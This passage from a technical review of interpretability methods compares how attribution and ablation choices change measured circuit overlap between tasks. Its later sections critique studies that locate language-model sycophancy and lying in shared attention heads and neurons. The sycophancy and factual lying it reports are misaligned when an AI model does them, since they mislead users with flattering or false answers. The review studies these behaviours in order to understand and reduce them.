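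Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method is part of the definition of the task. They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given.

### Overlap with a reference circuit

Instead of running these tests, some researchers check a new method by counting how many components or edges it shares with a published circuit. Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is a poor substitute. Circuits from attribution patching shared many components with reference circuits, yet some were completely unfaithful. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, attribution patching produced a useless circuit at every size below 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, it did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. Swapping that edge for an irrelevant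 one in a 100-edge circuit still leaves a Jaccard overlap of 0.98 with the original, but the altered circuit may not work at all.

They also tested whether overlap predicts that two tasks share a mechanism. For nine tasks, they took a circuit that was at least 85% faithful to its own task and ran it on each of the others. Faithfulness on the other task correlated with the overlap in components (0.86) and in edges (0.83). Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed, so it supports using overlap less strongly than the figures suggest.

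Intermediate overlap values did not reliably predict how well one task's circuit worked on another task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on categories. Jaccard overlap is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks too. Two variants of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each variant's circuit worked well on the other.

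Later work suggests that moderate overlap is even less informative. Bayat Makou and colleagues found moderate overlap between circuits whether or not the circuits were interchangeable. *Through the Looking Glass* searched for sufficient sets from two starting points. The pairs of sets it found for the same prediction had an overlap of 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs shared no components, even though every set produced the right token.

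Arora and colleagues used each task's ranking in Llama 3.1 8B to build circuits for other tasks, and found that circuits transferred better between tasks whose scores correlated more closely. Hanna and colleagues recommend running this kind of test whenever a study claims that two tasks share a mechanism, instead of relying on overlap alone. The result still depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit.

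## Overlap between six tasks under two attribution methods

The small model from the earlier sections can show how the scoring method changes the measured overlap between two behaviours. Adding two components, D and E, gives it a second behaviour:

metric 1 = A + B + 4 · min(C, 1)

metric 2 = A + D + 4 · min(E, 1)

The second behaviour works like the first, except that D and E replace B and C. D takes B's values (3 on clean prompts and 1 on corrupted ones), E takes C's values (4 and 0), and A is still 5 on every prompt. A component that doesn't appear in a behaviour's metric scores zero for that behaviour.

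| Method | Scores of A, B, C, D, E for behaviour 1 | Scores of A, B, C, D, E for behaviour 2 | Top components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 5, 3, 4, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 3, 4 | A and A |
| Gradient-times-activation, clean run | 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 3, 0 | A and A |
| Mean ablation | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | B and D |
| Activation patching | 0, 2, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 | C and E |

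With k = 1, the Jaccard overlap between the two behaviours is 1 under zero ablation and gradient-times-activation, and 0 under mean ablation and activation patching. Both results describe the model correctly, because both behaviours need A, but different components respond to the difference between clean and corrupted prompts in each.

The overlap also depends on the cut-off, k. With k = 2, zero ablation selects A and C for one behaviour and A and E for the other, an overlap of 1/3, while activation patching still gives 0. With k = 3, three components tie at zero for the last place under activation patching. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, A takes that place for both behaviours and the overlap rises to 1/5, the same as under zero ablation.

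### Three overlaps from one study

Li and Subramani measured overlap between tasks with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, in five models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. They posted the study in May 2026, and a later revision changed several of the figures.

The six tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In CopyColors, the model reads a passage about coloured objects and picks the colour of one of them. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain science exam questions.

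The corrupted prompts limit what the scores can detect. For addition, the corrupted prompt is a different sum. For logic, it changes one element so that the answer flips, and for IOI, it swaps the two names. For all three multiple-choice tasks, it keeps the question and reorders the answer choices. Both ARC prompts therefore test the same scientific knowledge, so a component that recalls a scientific fact may score low while one that tracks the position of the right choice scores high. Overlap between ARC and CopyColors could reflect the shared question format more than shared knowledge.

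For each task, the researchers scored every head and MLP block on 1,000 prompts, using the log-probability of the right answer as the metric. They took the top 10% on each prompt and kept the components that appeared in at least half of those sets. The resulting circuits overlap as follows:

| Circuits compared | Average Jaccard overlap | Shared fraction, if the circuits are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
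| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Two different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Two different tasks, both RelP | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Two tasks share, on average, nearly three quarters of their components under EAP-IG and just over half under RelP. Under both methods, changing the task alters the circuit less than changing the method does.

This gap has more to do with which kinds of component each method ranks highest than with the choice of baseline. The baseline drives the result in the small model, but it can't explain the gap here because EAP-IG and RelP both use the corrupted output as the baseline and would both give A a score of zero.

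### Circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks

In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selects MLP blocks almost exclusively. They make up 93.5% of the components in the Gemma 2 2B circuits and 98.5% in the instruction-tuned version. Each model has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and the top 10% contains 24 components. If nearly all of those 24 are MLP blocks, then almost every MLP block is selected for every task.

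The average Gemma 2 2B circuit has about 23 components, of which about 22 are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18. If circuits were random selections with this mix of blocks and heads, the circuits for two unrelated tasks would still have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.64, or 0.73 in the instruction-tuned model. Two random sets of the same size drawn from all 234 components would overlap by only 0.05.

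Li and Subramani report the average size of the shared core (the components in both tasks' circuits) for each model. The table shows each model's estimated overlap, which is this average divided by the size of the two circuits' union. This method gives slightly lower averages than calculating the Jaccard overlap for every pair and then averaging.

| Model | Components | MLP blocks | Shared core, EAP-IG | Shared core, RelP |
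|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 234 | 26 | 76% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 234 | 26 | 81% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 700 | 28 | 35% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 700 | 28 | 38% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,188 | 36 | 43% | 34% |

The two methods give almost the same overlap in both Llama models, and EAP-IG gives somewhat higher overlap in Qwen3-4B. Most of the difference between the averages of 0.56 and 0.38 comes from the two Gemma models, where the composition of the EAP-IG circuits makes high overlap unavoidable. Overlap in these two models is 76% and 81%, only modestly above the 64% and 73% expected from random selections with the same composition.

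The Gemma overlap also depends heavily on the cut-off. For Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the shared core is 48% of the union at the top 5%, 76% at the top 10% and 58% at the top 20%. For the instruction-tuned model, it is 45%, 81% and 59%. A top-5% circuit can include fewer than half the MLP blocks, so the circuits for two tasks can contain different ones. At 20%, the circuits include all the blocks, and the remaining components are heads. The overlap peaks at 10%, where the circuit size is closest to the number of blocks, and the main results use that cut-off.

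The small number of MLP blocks may not fully explain EAP-IG's higher overlap. At the top 5%, EAP-IG's overlap is also 10 to 14 percentage points higher than RelP's in the Llama and Qwen models. The top 5% in those models is large enough to include every MLP block, so the same crowding may occur there, but the sizes alone don't show that it does.

RelP's lower overlap in Gemma doesn't necessarily mean that it finds more separate circuits. In an earlier version of the study, RelP's Gemma circuits were roughly half heads and half MLP blocks. If that still holds, two random selections with the same composition in Gemma 2 2B would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.12, compared with the 0.34 in the table. By this measure, RelP's overlap exceeds the level expected from composition by more than EAP-IG's does, even though RelP's raw overlap is less than half as large.

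The mix of heads and MLP blocks in each circuit also limits how much the two methods can agree on the same task. A 20-component circuit that is half heads can share at most about 12 components with a 23-component circuit that has only one or two heads. Their Jaccard overlap can therefore be at most a little under 0.4, so the average of 0.23 partly reflects disagreement about whether heads or MLP blocks matter more. In the Llama models, the two methods have similar amounts of overlap across tasks, but the components that recur may differ between methods.

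One could distinguish these possibilities by ranking heads and MLP blocks separately, as Arora and colleagues did when they compared gradient methods with full patching. If EAP-IG still found more overlap than RelP among heads alone, the scarcity of MLP blocks couldn't explain the difference.

### What the shared components do

The tasks may overlap heavily because they all need the same components, not because the method is flawed. MLP blocks plausibly do work that all later computation relies on, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a more useful form. Li and Subramani suggest this explanation and add that reusing components across tasks could help a model generalise.

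A component can also do different work for different tasks. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so one MLP block may hold some features for addition and others for science questions. The block then appears in both circuits even if the tasks share no features. Overlap in components therefore doesn't show that two tasks use the same computation.

In an earlier version, all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 22 components, of which 19 were MLP blocks and three were heads. All three heads seemed to be attention sinks, which send most of their attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text and so probably carry little information about the task.

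The revised analysis also finds three shared heads, but two of them are new, and only L4H10 is clearly a sink, with 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token. L15H18 puts 14% of its attention on that token and 74% on the body of the prompt, including 34% on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in IOI. A head that attends to the relevant tokens in both tasks could be a general mechanism for retrieving them, which would make the overlap meaningful. L9H21 splits its attention between the first token and the prompt.

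These figures come from 16 prompts per task and cover only attention from the final position. They show which positions a head attends to, but not what it outputs or whether the model uses that output. The shared MLP blocks, which make up most of the overlap, have not been analyzed in a comparable way.

### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Overlap counts shared members without weighing how much each one matters. Li and Subramani also zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. For each task, they calculated

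specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing its own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other five circuits

A large positive gap means a task depends more on its own circuit than on the others. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP (1.3 and 6.2 in an earlier version). With either method, removing another task's circuit harmed a task nearly as much as removing its own.

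Near-zero gaps in damage are unsurprising when the circuits are nearly the same. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had Jaccard overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for logic and IOI were identical, so swapping one for the other can't change the damage.

A gap can also be zero because both removals destroy the behaviour. In the earlier version's results for RelP, removing the addition circuit from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by 100 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowered it by the same amount on average. Accuracy could not fall any further, so the test couldn't detect whether the addition circuit mattered more. Zeroing 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks probably has a similar effect on many tasks.

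The logic task has the opposite problem. The models started with accuracies of 57–88% on true-or-false questions, and instruction-tuned Gemma, at 57%, did little better than guessing. That leaves little performance to lose, and the "circuit" may not describe a working mechanism. IOI avoids this problem because all five models scored 100% on it.

To find out whether anything task-specific remained outside the overlap, the researchers divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task. Removing the core did the most damage. For every task except addition, removing the exclusive components did no more damage than removing random components of the same types. These components may be noise in the scores, or they may have an effect only in combination with the core.

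Individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Their specificity gaps averaged 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP. Circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two ARC sets, but few of the neurons recurred across prompts for the same task.

### Is RelP's lower overlap more accurate?

RelP's lower overlap and larger specificity gap are not enough to show that it finds the components that belong to each task. A method can also lower the overlap between tasks by selecting components that matter little for any of them, and two random lists would overlap least of all. Jafari and colleagues designed RelP to approximate patching more closely than ordinary attribution patching does, which makes the task-specific explanation more attractive but does not rule out the other.

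Li and Subramani tested whether each circuit mattered by comparing its removal with the removal of a random control set from the rest of the model:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the model scores 90% when intact, 80% with the control removed and 35% with the circuit removed, necessity is 0.5. A value near zero means removing the circuit lowered the score no more than removing the control did. Mean necessity was 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits and only 0.11 for RelP circuits, so this test does not support the idea that RelP's overlap is lower because it selects circuits more accurately.

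The size of that difference is uncertain because the control can run out of MLP blocks. It is supposed to have as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. When an EAP-IG circuit contains 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, only four remain for a control that needs 22. In an earlier version's tables, the top 10% of Llama-3.2-3B for addition averaged 42 heads and all 28 MLP blocks, leaving no MLP blocks for the control. A control with too few MLP blocks would probably do too little damage, which would inflate EAP-IG's necessity.

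RelP's control may bias its necessity in the opposite direction. RelP's circuits lie in later layers than EAP-IG's and leave out more MLP blocks, so a random control can include the early blocks whose output feeds every later layer. Zeroing those blocks could ruin the model's predictions, which would make RelP's necessity low even if it had correctly found the components specific to the task. The accuracy lost by removing each circuit, without subtracting a control, would be a useful check on both figures, though it would favour the larger circuit.

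RelP's circuits are also less consistent from prompt to prompt. In an earlier version of the study, the components kept for a task included a median of 90.7% of each prompt's own top components under EAP-IG and 61.1% under RelP. If a method's selections vary this much within a task, they will differ between two tasks even when the model uses the same components for both.

The consistency threshold affects the comparison for the same reason. When the researchers required a component to appear in the top set on every prompt instead of on half of them, RelP's average cross-task overlap fell from 0.38 to nearly zero as its circuits shrank, while EAP-IG's stayed substantial. A researcher using the stricter rule could report that tasks share almost nothing under RelP, but that result would be based on tiny circuits, some of them empty.

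### Where the gradient comes from, and which sign counts

In Li and Subramani's comparison, EAP-IG and RelP differ both in the rule for passing the gradient backward and in the prompts used to compute it. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, from fully corrupted to four fifths clean, while RelP uses only the fully corrupted prompt.

In the small model, changing only the point at which a method is evaluated makes a large difference to C's score. RelP's rule for activation functions gives C its correct score of 4 on the clean prompt, but 16 on the corrupted one, where the switch has its full slope. EAP-IG's score also depends on which blends of the two prompts it includes. The formula given earlier used five blends, from one-fifth clean to fully clean, and gave C a score of 3.2. Shifting all five towards the corrupted prompt, as in this study, gives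 6.4.

One result suggests that the point where the gradient is taken mattered less in the real models. Li and Subramani found a mean rank correlation of 0.977 between EAP-IG and attribution patching with the clean-run gradient, so averaging along the path barely changed the ranking. RelP's modified backward rules are therefore the more likely source of the low rank correlation (0.36) between its scores and EAP-IG's. But Li and Subramani's comparison doesn't isolate the gradient at the corrupted end, and a correlation over the whole list can hide changes among the top-ranked components. Running RelP on the clean prompt, or attribution patching on the corrupted one, would test the effects of the point and the rules separately.

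The signs also need checking because, as written, the EAP-IG formula subtracts the clean output from the corrupted one, while the RelP formula does the reverse. A component that raises the right answer's log-probability by 2 would score about −2 under EAP-IG and +2 under RelP. The study defines a circuit as the top K per cent by attribution score, without mentioning absolute values. If the researchers had used these formulas and ranked by signed score, EAP-IG would have put the components that most oppose the right answer at the top, and the two rankings would probably correlate negatively. The positive correlation suggests that they took absolute values or aligned the signs in the code.

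Ranking components by absolute value can give a different overlap from ranking only those with positive scores. Suppose a component scores +3 for one task and −3 for another. A ranking by absolute value counts it as shared, but a ranking of positive scores includes it for only one task. Published overlap studies use both conventions. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) ranks edges by absolute EAP-IG score and compares the top 2.5% and 5%. It also tests how well each task's circuit supports the other tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, so a neuron that suppresses two tasks would not count toward their overlap.

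### Zero and mean ablation of the same circuits

Li and Subramani removed the same circuits again with mean ablation to check whether zero ablation had distorted the results. The accuracy losses under the two ablations had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 for both EAP-IG and RelP. Each correlation covers 180 cases, one for every combination of model, tested task and removed circuit. Necessity also changed little, and for EAP-IG it averaged 0.59 under mean ablation and 0.56 under zero ablation. The finding that removing one task's circuit harms performance on the other tasks therefore doesn't depend on zero ablation.

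Like the five-head check in Llama-3.1-8B, this check re-scores fixed sets, so it doesn't show whether zero and mean ablation would select the same top 10%, or how much overlap between tasks a ranking by either ablation would produce.

### Comparing pairs of tasks under one method

Overlap varies so much with the method that comparing pairs of tasks is more informative than any single figure. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares the average overlap of tasks within the same domain with the average across domains, then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with the domain labels shuffled. Neurons that rank highly for every task raise both averages, so they can't by themselves produce a difference between the two.

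In a rougher comparison based on Li and Subramani's results, the two ARC sets had Jaccard overlaps of 0.76 to 0.96 across models and methods, well above the averages of 0.56 and 0.38 for all pairs. Under both EAP-IG and RelP, the ARC sets therefore share more components than most pairs of tasks, although they also share a question format and a way of corrupting the prompts. Under RelP, CopyColors and the ARC sets overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, even though the CopyColors questions are about colours in a passage and the ARC questions are about science.

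## Overlap between closely related behaviours, from sycophancy and lying to arithmetic

Tasks as different as addition and science questions may share components only because every task requires them. A common mechanism is more plausible when the behaviours are closely related. Pandey's study of sycophancy and lying reports that, across twelve models from five labs, the same small set of attention heads carries a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement alone and when a user says they believe it. The April 2026 paper and the version listed for the International Conference on Machine Learning both make this claim.

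The prompts come from trivia questions with one right and one wrong answer. For sycophancy, the user states a right or wrong belief about the answer and asks "Am I correct?" For factual lying, the model has to say whether a statement giving the right or wrong answer is true.

Pandey scores each head by how much its average output changes between the two conditions, and calls this a first-order attribution. But the score contains no gradient, so it doesn't measure how much the change affects the answer. Suppose one head's output changes by 4 in a direction where the metric has a slope of 0.1, and another's changes by 1 in a direction where the slope is 3. The score ranks the first head higher. If the metric is linear, patching the heads changes it by 0.4 and 3 respectively, so patching ranks the second head higher.

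### Ranking the same heads by activation patching

Pandey checked the ranking by patching every head separately in three models. The table shows how many top heads sycophancy and lying share under each method. "Ratio" is the shared count divided by chance overlap, recalculated here from k²/N.

| Model | Heads | Shared, output change | Ratio | Jaccard | Shared, patching | Ratio | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
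| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 13 of 15 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 10 of 15 | 9.2 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 11 of 19 | 10.2 | 0.41 | 11 of 15 | 16.4 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 21 of 32 | 21.0 | 0.49 | 3 of 15 | 13.7 | 0.11 |

The paper reports that the overlap for patching in Llama-3.1-8B is 2.8 times what chance would produce, but its formula gives 13.7. The error may come from dividing Llama's three shared heads by Gemma's chance overlap of 1.08, which gives 2.8. Two random sets of 15 heads would share three or more about once in a thousand draws, so the Llama overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

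The corrected ratio still overstates the Llama result. The largest possible ratio is N/k, so a ratio of 21 for the top 32 heads is about two thirds of the maximum of 32, while 13.7 for the top 15 is a fifth of the maximum of 68. In the output-change ranking, k is roughly the square root of the number of heads, so chance overlap is always close to one head. The patching comparison uses k = 15 for all three models, so some of the drop in Llama could come from the smaller k.

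Pandey concludes that patching corroborates the original ranking. Patching does confirm substantial overlap in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama the two behaviours share only 3 of their top 15 heads, which doesn't support the claim that the same small set of heads drives both.

Even if both methods showed high overlap between behaviours, they could still select different heads, because their scores correlate at only 0.41 to 0.61. The output-change ranking is highly repeatable, with correlations of about 0.99 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B when the trivia dataset was replaced with another, but that doesn't make it a good guide to patching effects.

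### Testing the shared heads as a group

Pandey tested the shared heads as a group, instead of patching each head individually, in models with more than 8 billion parameters. In the table, "restoring" means patching the heads' clean outputs back in, and a positive figure means the effect was in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

| Model | Shared heads restored | Random heads restored | Shared heads mean-ablated | Random heads mean-ablated |
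|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Mistral's shared heads pass both tests, but in the two 70B models only patching has the predicted effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since the shared set makes up about 1% of the heads and others could compensate. The OR gate described earlier produces the same pattern. But the two tests differ in the replacement value and the direction of the intervention, and neither identifies any heads that compensate.

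The −20.1% in Llama-3.3-70B also needs an explanation, because it is larger than the patching effect. Its reported p-value of 1.0 suggests a one-sided test, which can't detect an effect in the opposite direction. So the heads may matter in that model, but in a way the hypothesis doesn't predict.

A separate test measured how often the models agreed with a false belief. Mean ablation of the shared heads raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B, with an interval from −10 to +17, and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Projection ablation, which removes only the part of the activations along one direction, raised it by 10.5 and 27 points, respectively. Pandey attributes the weak result in Llama-3.3-70B to its low starting rate of 3.5%, but that can't be the whole explanation, because projection ablation raised the rate much more from the same starting point.

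Zeroing the shared heads has large effects in smaller models, but the direction varies. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered sycophancy by 61 points. The heads clearly affect agreement in both models, but they can't be described simply as carrying a signal that makes the model disagree.

The keep-only test further complicates the Gemma result. Pandey ablated every attention head, then restored the shared heads in order of importance. Restoring two heads brought sycophancy back to the full model's rate of 32%, and the rate peaked at 58%. Removing these heads from the intact model therefore increases sycophancy, but so does restoring them to a model with no working heads. In Phi-4, restoring one of 1,600 heads raised sycophancy from 1% to 41%. A model with one working head can barely process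 the question, so some of this agreement may be a general tendency to answer "yes".

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another along a chosen connection. The effects of individual connections correlated above 0.97 across sycophancy, factual lying and instructed lying in Gemma-2-2B, and at 0.988 to 0.995 in Phi-4. A few strong connections can dominate such a correlation, but they would still have to be important for all three behaviours.

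### Detecting an error and registering an opinion

Sycophancy and lying may share heads partly because Pandey's prompts for both vary in whether a claim is true. The claim is the user's belief in the sycophancy prompts and a statement in the lying prompts. A head that responds to truth will therefore rank highly for both behaviours, even if it has no role in deferring to the user.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, make this objection and use a different contrast. They gave models four-choice science questions with and without a user's wrong opinion, and kept the questions where the opinion switched the model from a right answer to a wrong one. They then patched each head's output at the final token from the run without an opinion into the run with one. In a third version, they swapped the letters of two choices. This changes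 the letter of the right answer without introducing an opinion, so they can use it to identify heads that retrieve answers in general.

In Llama-3.1-8B, heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both comparisons, with a correlation of 0.85. For earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and some of them, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Ablating a small set of these opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

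Ablating opinion heads reduces sycophancy, whereas zeroing Pandey's shared heads increases it in Gemma-2-2B. These results are compatible if the opinion heads carry information about what the user thinks and the shared heads carry information that the user is wrong. Only the shared heads would then have an obvious reason to overlap with the heads involved in lying.

One of Pandey's results fits this interpretation. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which share base weights but differ in later training, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of top heads that sycophancy shares with lying fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey concludes that training left the mechanism in place and changed what the model does with its signal. The overlap is therefore a poor guide to how often the model agrees with false beliefs.

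Chen and colleagues also compared the ten early heads with the largest patching effects across different ways of expressing an opinion. The original format, in which the user names an answer by its letter, shared eight of its ten heads with each of three others: free-form questions, opinions given in a second turn, and opinions that described an answer without using its words. It shared four with prompts in which the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?").

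Two random sets of ten from the 544 heads in those layers would share about 0.18 heads on average, so four shared heads is about 22 times the number expected by chance. But four is well below the eight shared by the other formats, so the researchers treat doubt as a different mechanism. Some heads make the model less likely to give the user's answer when the user names one, but make it abandon its own answer when the user only expresses doubt. A ranking by absolute value could count such heads as shared despite these opposite effects.

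Restricting the comparison to early layers probably also makes the two forms of sycophancy appear less alike. The late heads that retrieve answers had large effects in both of the original patching comparisons. If they are equally important under doubt, a top-ten list drawn from all layers would contain more of them, and the overlap would be larger.

### Shared heads that write in different directions

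A head can rank highly for two behaviours and still contribute something different to each. Pandey's clearest example is opinion agreement, where the user gives a view on a question with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, the top-ranked heads for sycophancy, factual lying and opinion agreement overlapped 51 to 1,755 times as much as expected by chance.

These ratios are so large because three random lists rarely share any heads. The expected overlap is k³/N², or 0.08 heads in Gemma-2-2B, so a ratio of 51 corresponds to just four shared heads out of 15.

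A head can rank highly for two behaviours yet write in a different direction for each. The opinion direction had a cosine similarity below 0.14, in absolute value, with the direction for factual correctness, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. A ranking does not show this difference. For example, if a head's output changes by (3, 0) for sycophancy and by (0, 3) for opinion agreement, its score is 3 for both, so it can reach the top of both lists. But a later component that reads only the first number would respond only to the sycophancy signal.

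Zeroing the heads common to all three behaviours had small effects on opinion agreement, and their direction varied by model. It made Gemma-2-2B slightly more likely to agree but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's agreement rate by 6.5 points. Pandey concludes that opinion agreement reuses the heads' positions but not the full circuit.

The same distinction applies to the main finding. The table shows how closely the top 20 heads' outputs for sycophancy and lying align in six models.

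| Model | Average cosine | Heads above 0.5 | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 20 of 20 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | 15 of 20 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 13 of 20 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.52 | 10 of 20 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 7 of 20 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 8 of 20 | −0.27 |

The heads align best in Gemma-2-2B, which is also the model tested in the most detail. Llama-3.1-8B has weak alignment and the lowest overlap under patching. When Pandey compared the two behaviours' directions in Llama's whole residual stream, the cosine was 0.437. Shuffling the labels gave a 95th percentile of 0.38, so even this moderate alignment is only slightly above what the procedure can produce by chance.

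A scoring method can create overlap without any alignment, as in Gemma-3-27B. Sycophancy and lying share eight of this model's top 15 heads, 70.5 times the overlap expected by chance, but the average cosine for the top 20 is 0.06. Heads in the first layer dominate both rankings because their outputs are about 100 times larger than those of heads in other layers. Pandey excluded this model from the analysis of individual heads. Other models may have milder versions of the problem, although a control with heads of similar weight size suggests that size alone doesn't explain the results. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the logit difference by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for the control heads. The gap was much smaller in Mistral-7B, where the shifts were 0.45 and 0.31.

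*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), by contrast, reports limited overlap between its sycophancy direction and previously identified "truthful" directions, and concludes that the two mechanisms are related but distinct. Pandey attributes the conflicting results to differences in prompt format, but the type of sycophancy could also explain them. The influential heads in that paper attend strongly to expressions of doubt, and Chen and colleagues found that doubt alone involves partly different heads.

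A head that writes in different output directions for different behaviours may still be performing related computations. For example, it might copy information from the user's statement in every case, with only the copied content changing. Whether this counts as one computation depends on if the question is about the copying or the content.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested for a shared role more directly. It used path patching in GPT-2 medium to compare the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, a task about the colour of an object in a list, and found that about 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one old model and one way of finding the heads.

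The paper also found that, in both tasks, some of those heads detected repeated items and others moved the answer to the output. Inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the wrong name in IOI, were also active in Colored Objects, but their signal there was noisy and didn't help. When the researchers made the model behave more as it does on IOI, accuracy on Colored Objects rose sharply and the later heads changed as predicted. This is better evidence of a reusable mechanism than the 78% overlap, because it shows that the heads can do the same job in both tasks. It also shows that an unmodified head can appear in both circuits but do its job well in only one.

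### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared unsupported yielding, where a model abandons a right answer because the user objects, with rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. They used attribution patching between conversations with and without the second message, and ranked MLP neurons and attention heads separately by absolute score.

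The two behaviours shared 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Across four models and four datasets, they shared 38–90% of their top 50 neurons and 26–80% of their top 5,000, whereas random sets of these sizes would share at most 0.03% and about 2%, respectively. In some cases the overlap falls steeply as more neurons are included, such as from 90% of the top 50 to 59% of the top 5,000 for Gemma-3-4B on TruthfulQA.

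Several features of the scoring could raise the overlap. Both scores compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so a neuron that responds to any second message could rank highly for both behaviours. An irrelevant second message would be a useful control. Both scores also use the same metric, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Neurons that directly affect these log-probabilities may rank highly whatever caused the change, and in three of the four models the top neurons are most concentrated in the final layer. Because neurons are ranked by absolute value, a neuron also counts as shared even if it lowers this difference under pressure and raises it with evidence.

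Ma and colleagues averaged the yielding score over all the questions that a model had first answered correctly, including those on which it didn't yield. Qwen3-8B yielded on only 3.9% of these questions in AQuA, a set of algebra problems, so its "yielding" neurons mostly reflect how it responds to pressure while keeping its answer. These neurons still overlap with the updating neurons by 74% at k = 50.

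To check that the selected components mattered, the researchers patched their activations from the conversation with feedback into the one without it. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, the top 5,000 recovered 63–85% of the change in the metric, while random sets recovered almost none. As Ma and colleagues point out, this tests each behaviour separately, so it doesn't show whether the two share a mechanism. One could test that by patching only the shared neurons, then only those specific to each behaviour.

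Their training experiments give independent evidence of a connection. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset lowered yielding by 32.9 points but also lowered updating by about 50. They suggest that the shared components help explain this trade-off and that models with less overlap are easier to improve selectively. The averages across their four datasets don't show that pattern:

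| Model | Neurons shared, k = 50 | Neurons shared, k = 5,000 | Datasets with a trade-off after joint training | Selective steering settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 84% | 66% | 1 of 4 | 5 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 56% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73% | 53% | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 48% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 9 |

Joint training taught a model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence. The steering settings add a direction to the model's activations after removing the part the two behaviours share. A setting is selective if it improves updating on evidence without increasing yielding to pressure. Gemma has the most overlap, yet it has the most selective settings and ties for the fewest trade-offs, while Qwen has the least overlap and the most trade-offs. Overlap evidently didn't predict which models were hard to train selectively, though four models are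 too few to establish a relationship, and Qwen rarely yielded to begin with, which left little to improve.

### Arithmetic and language

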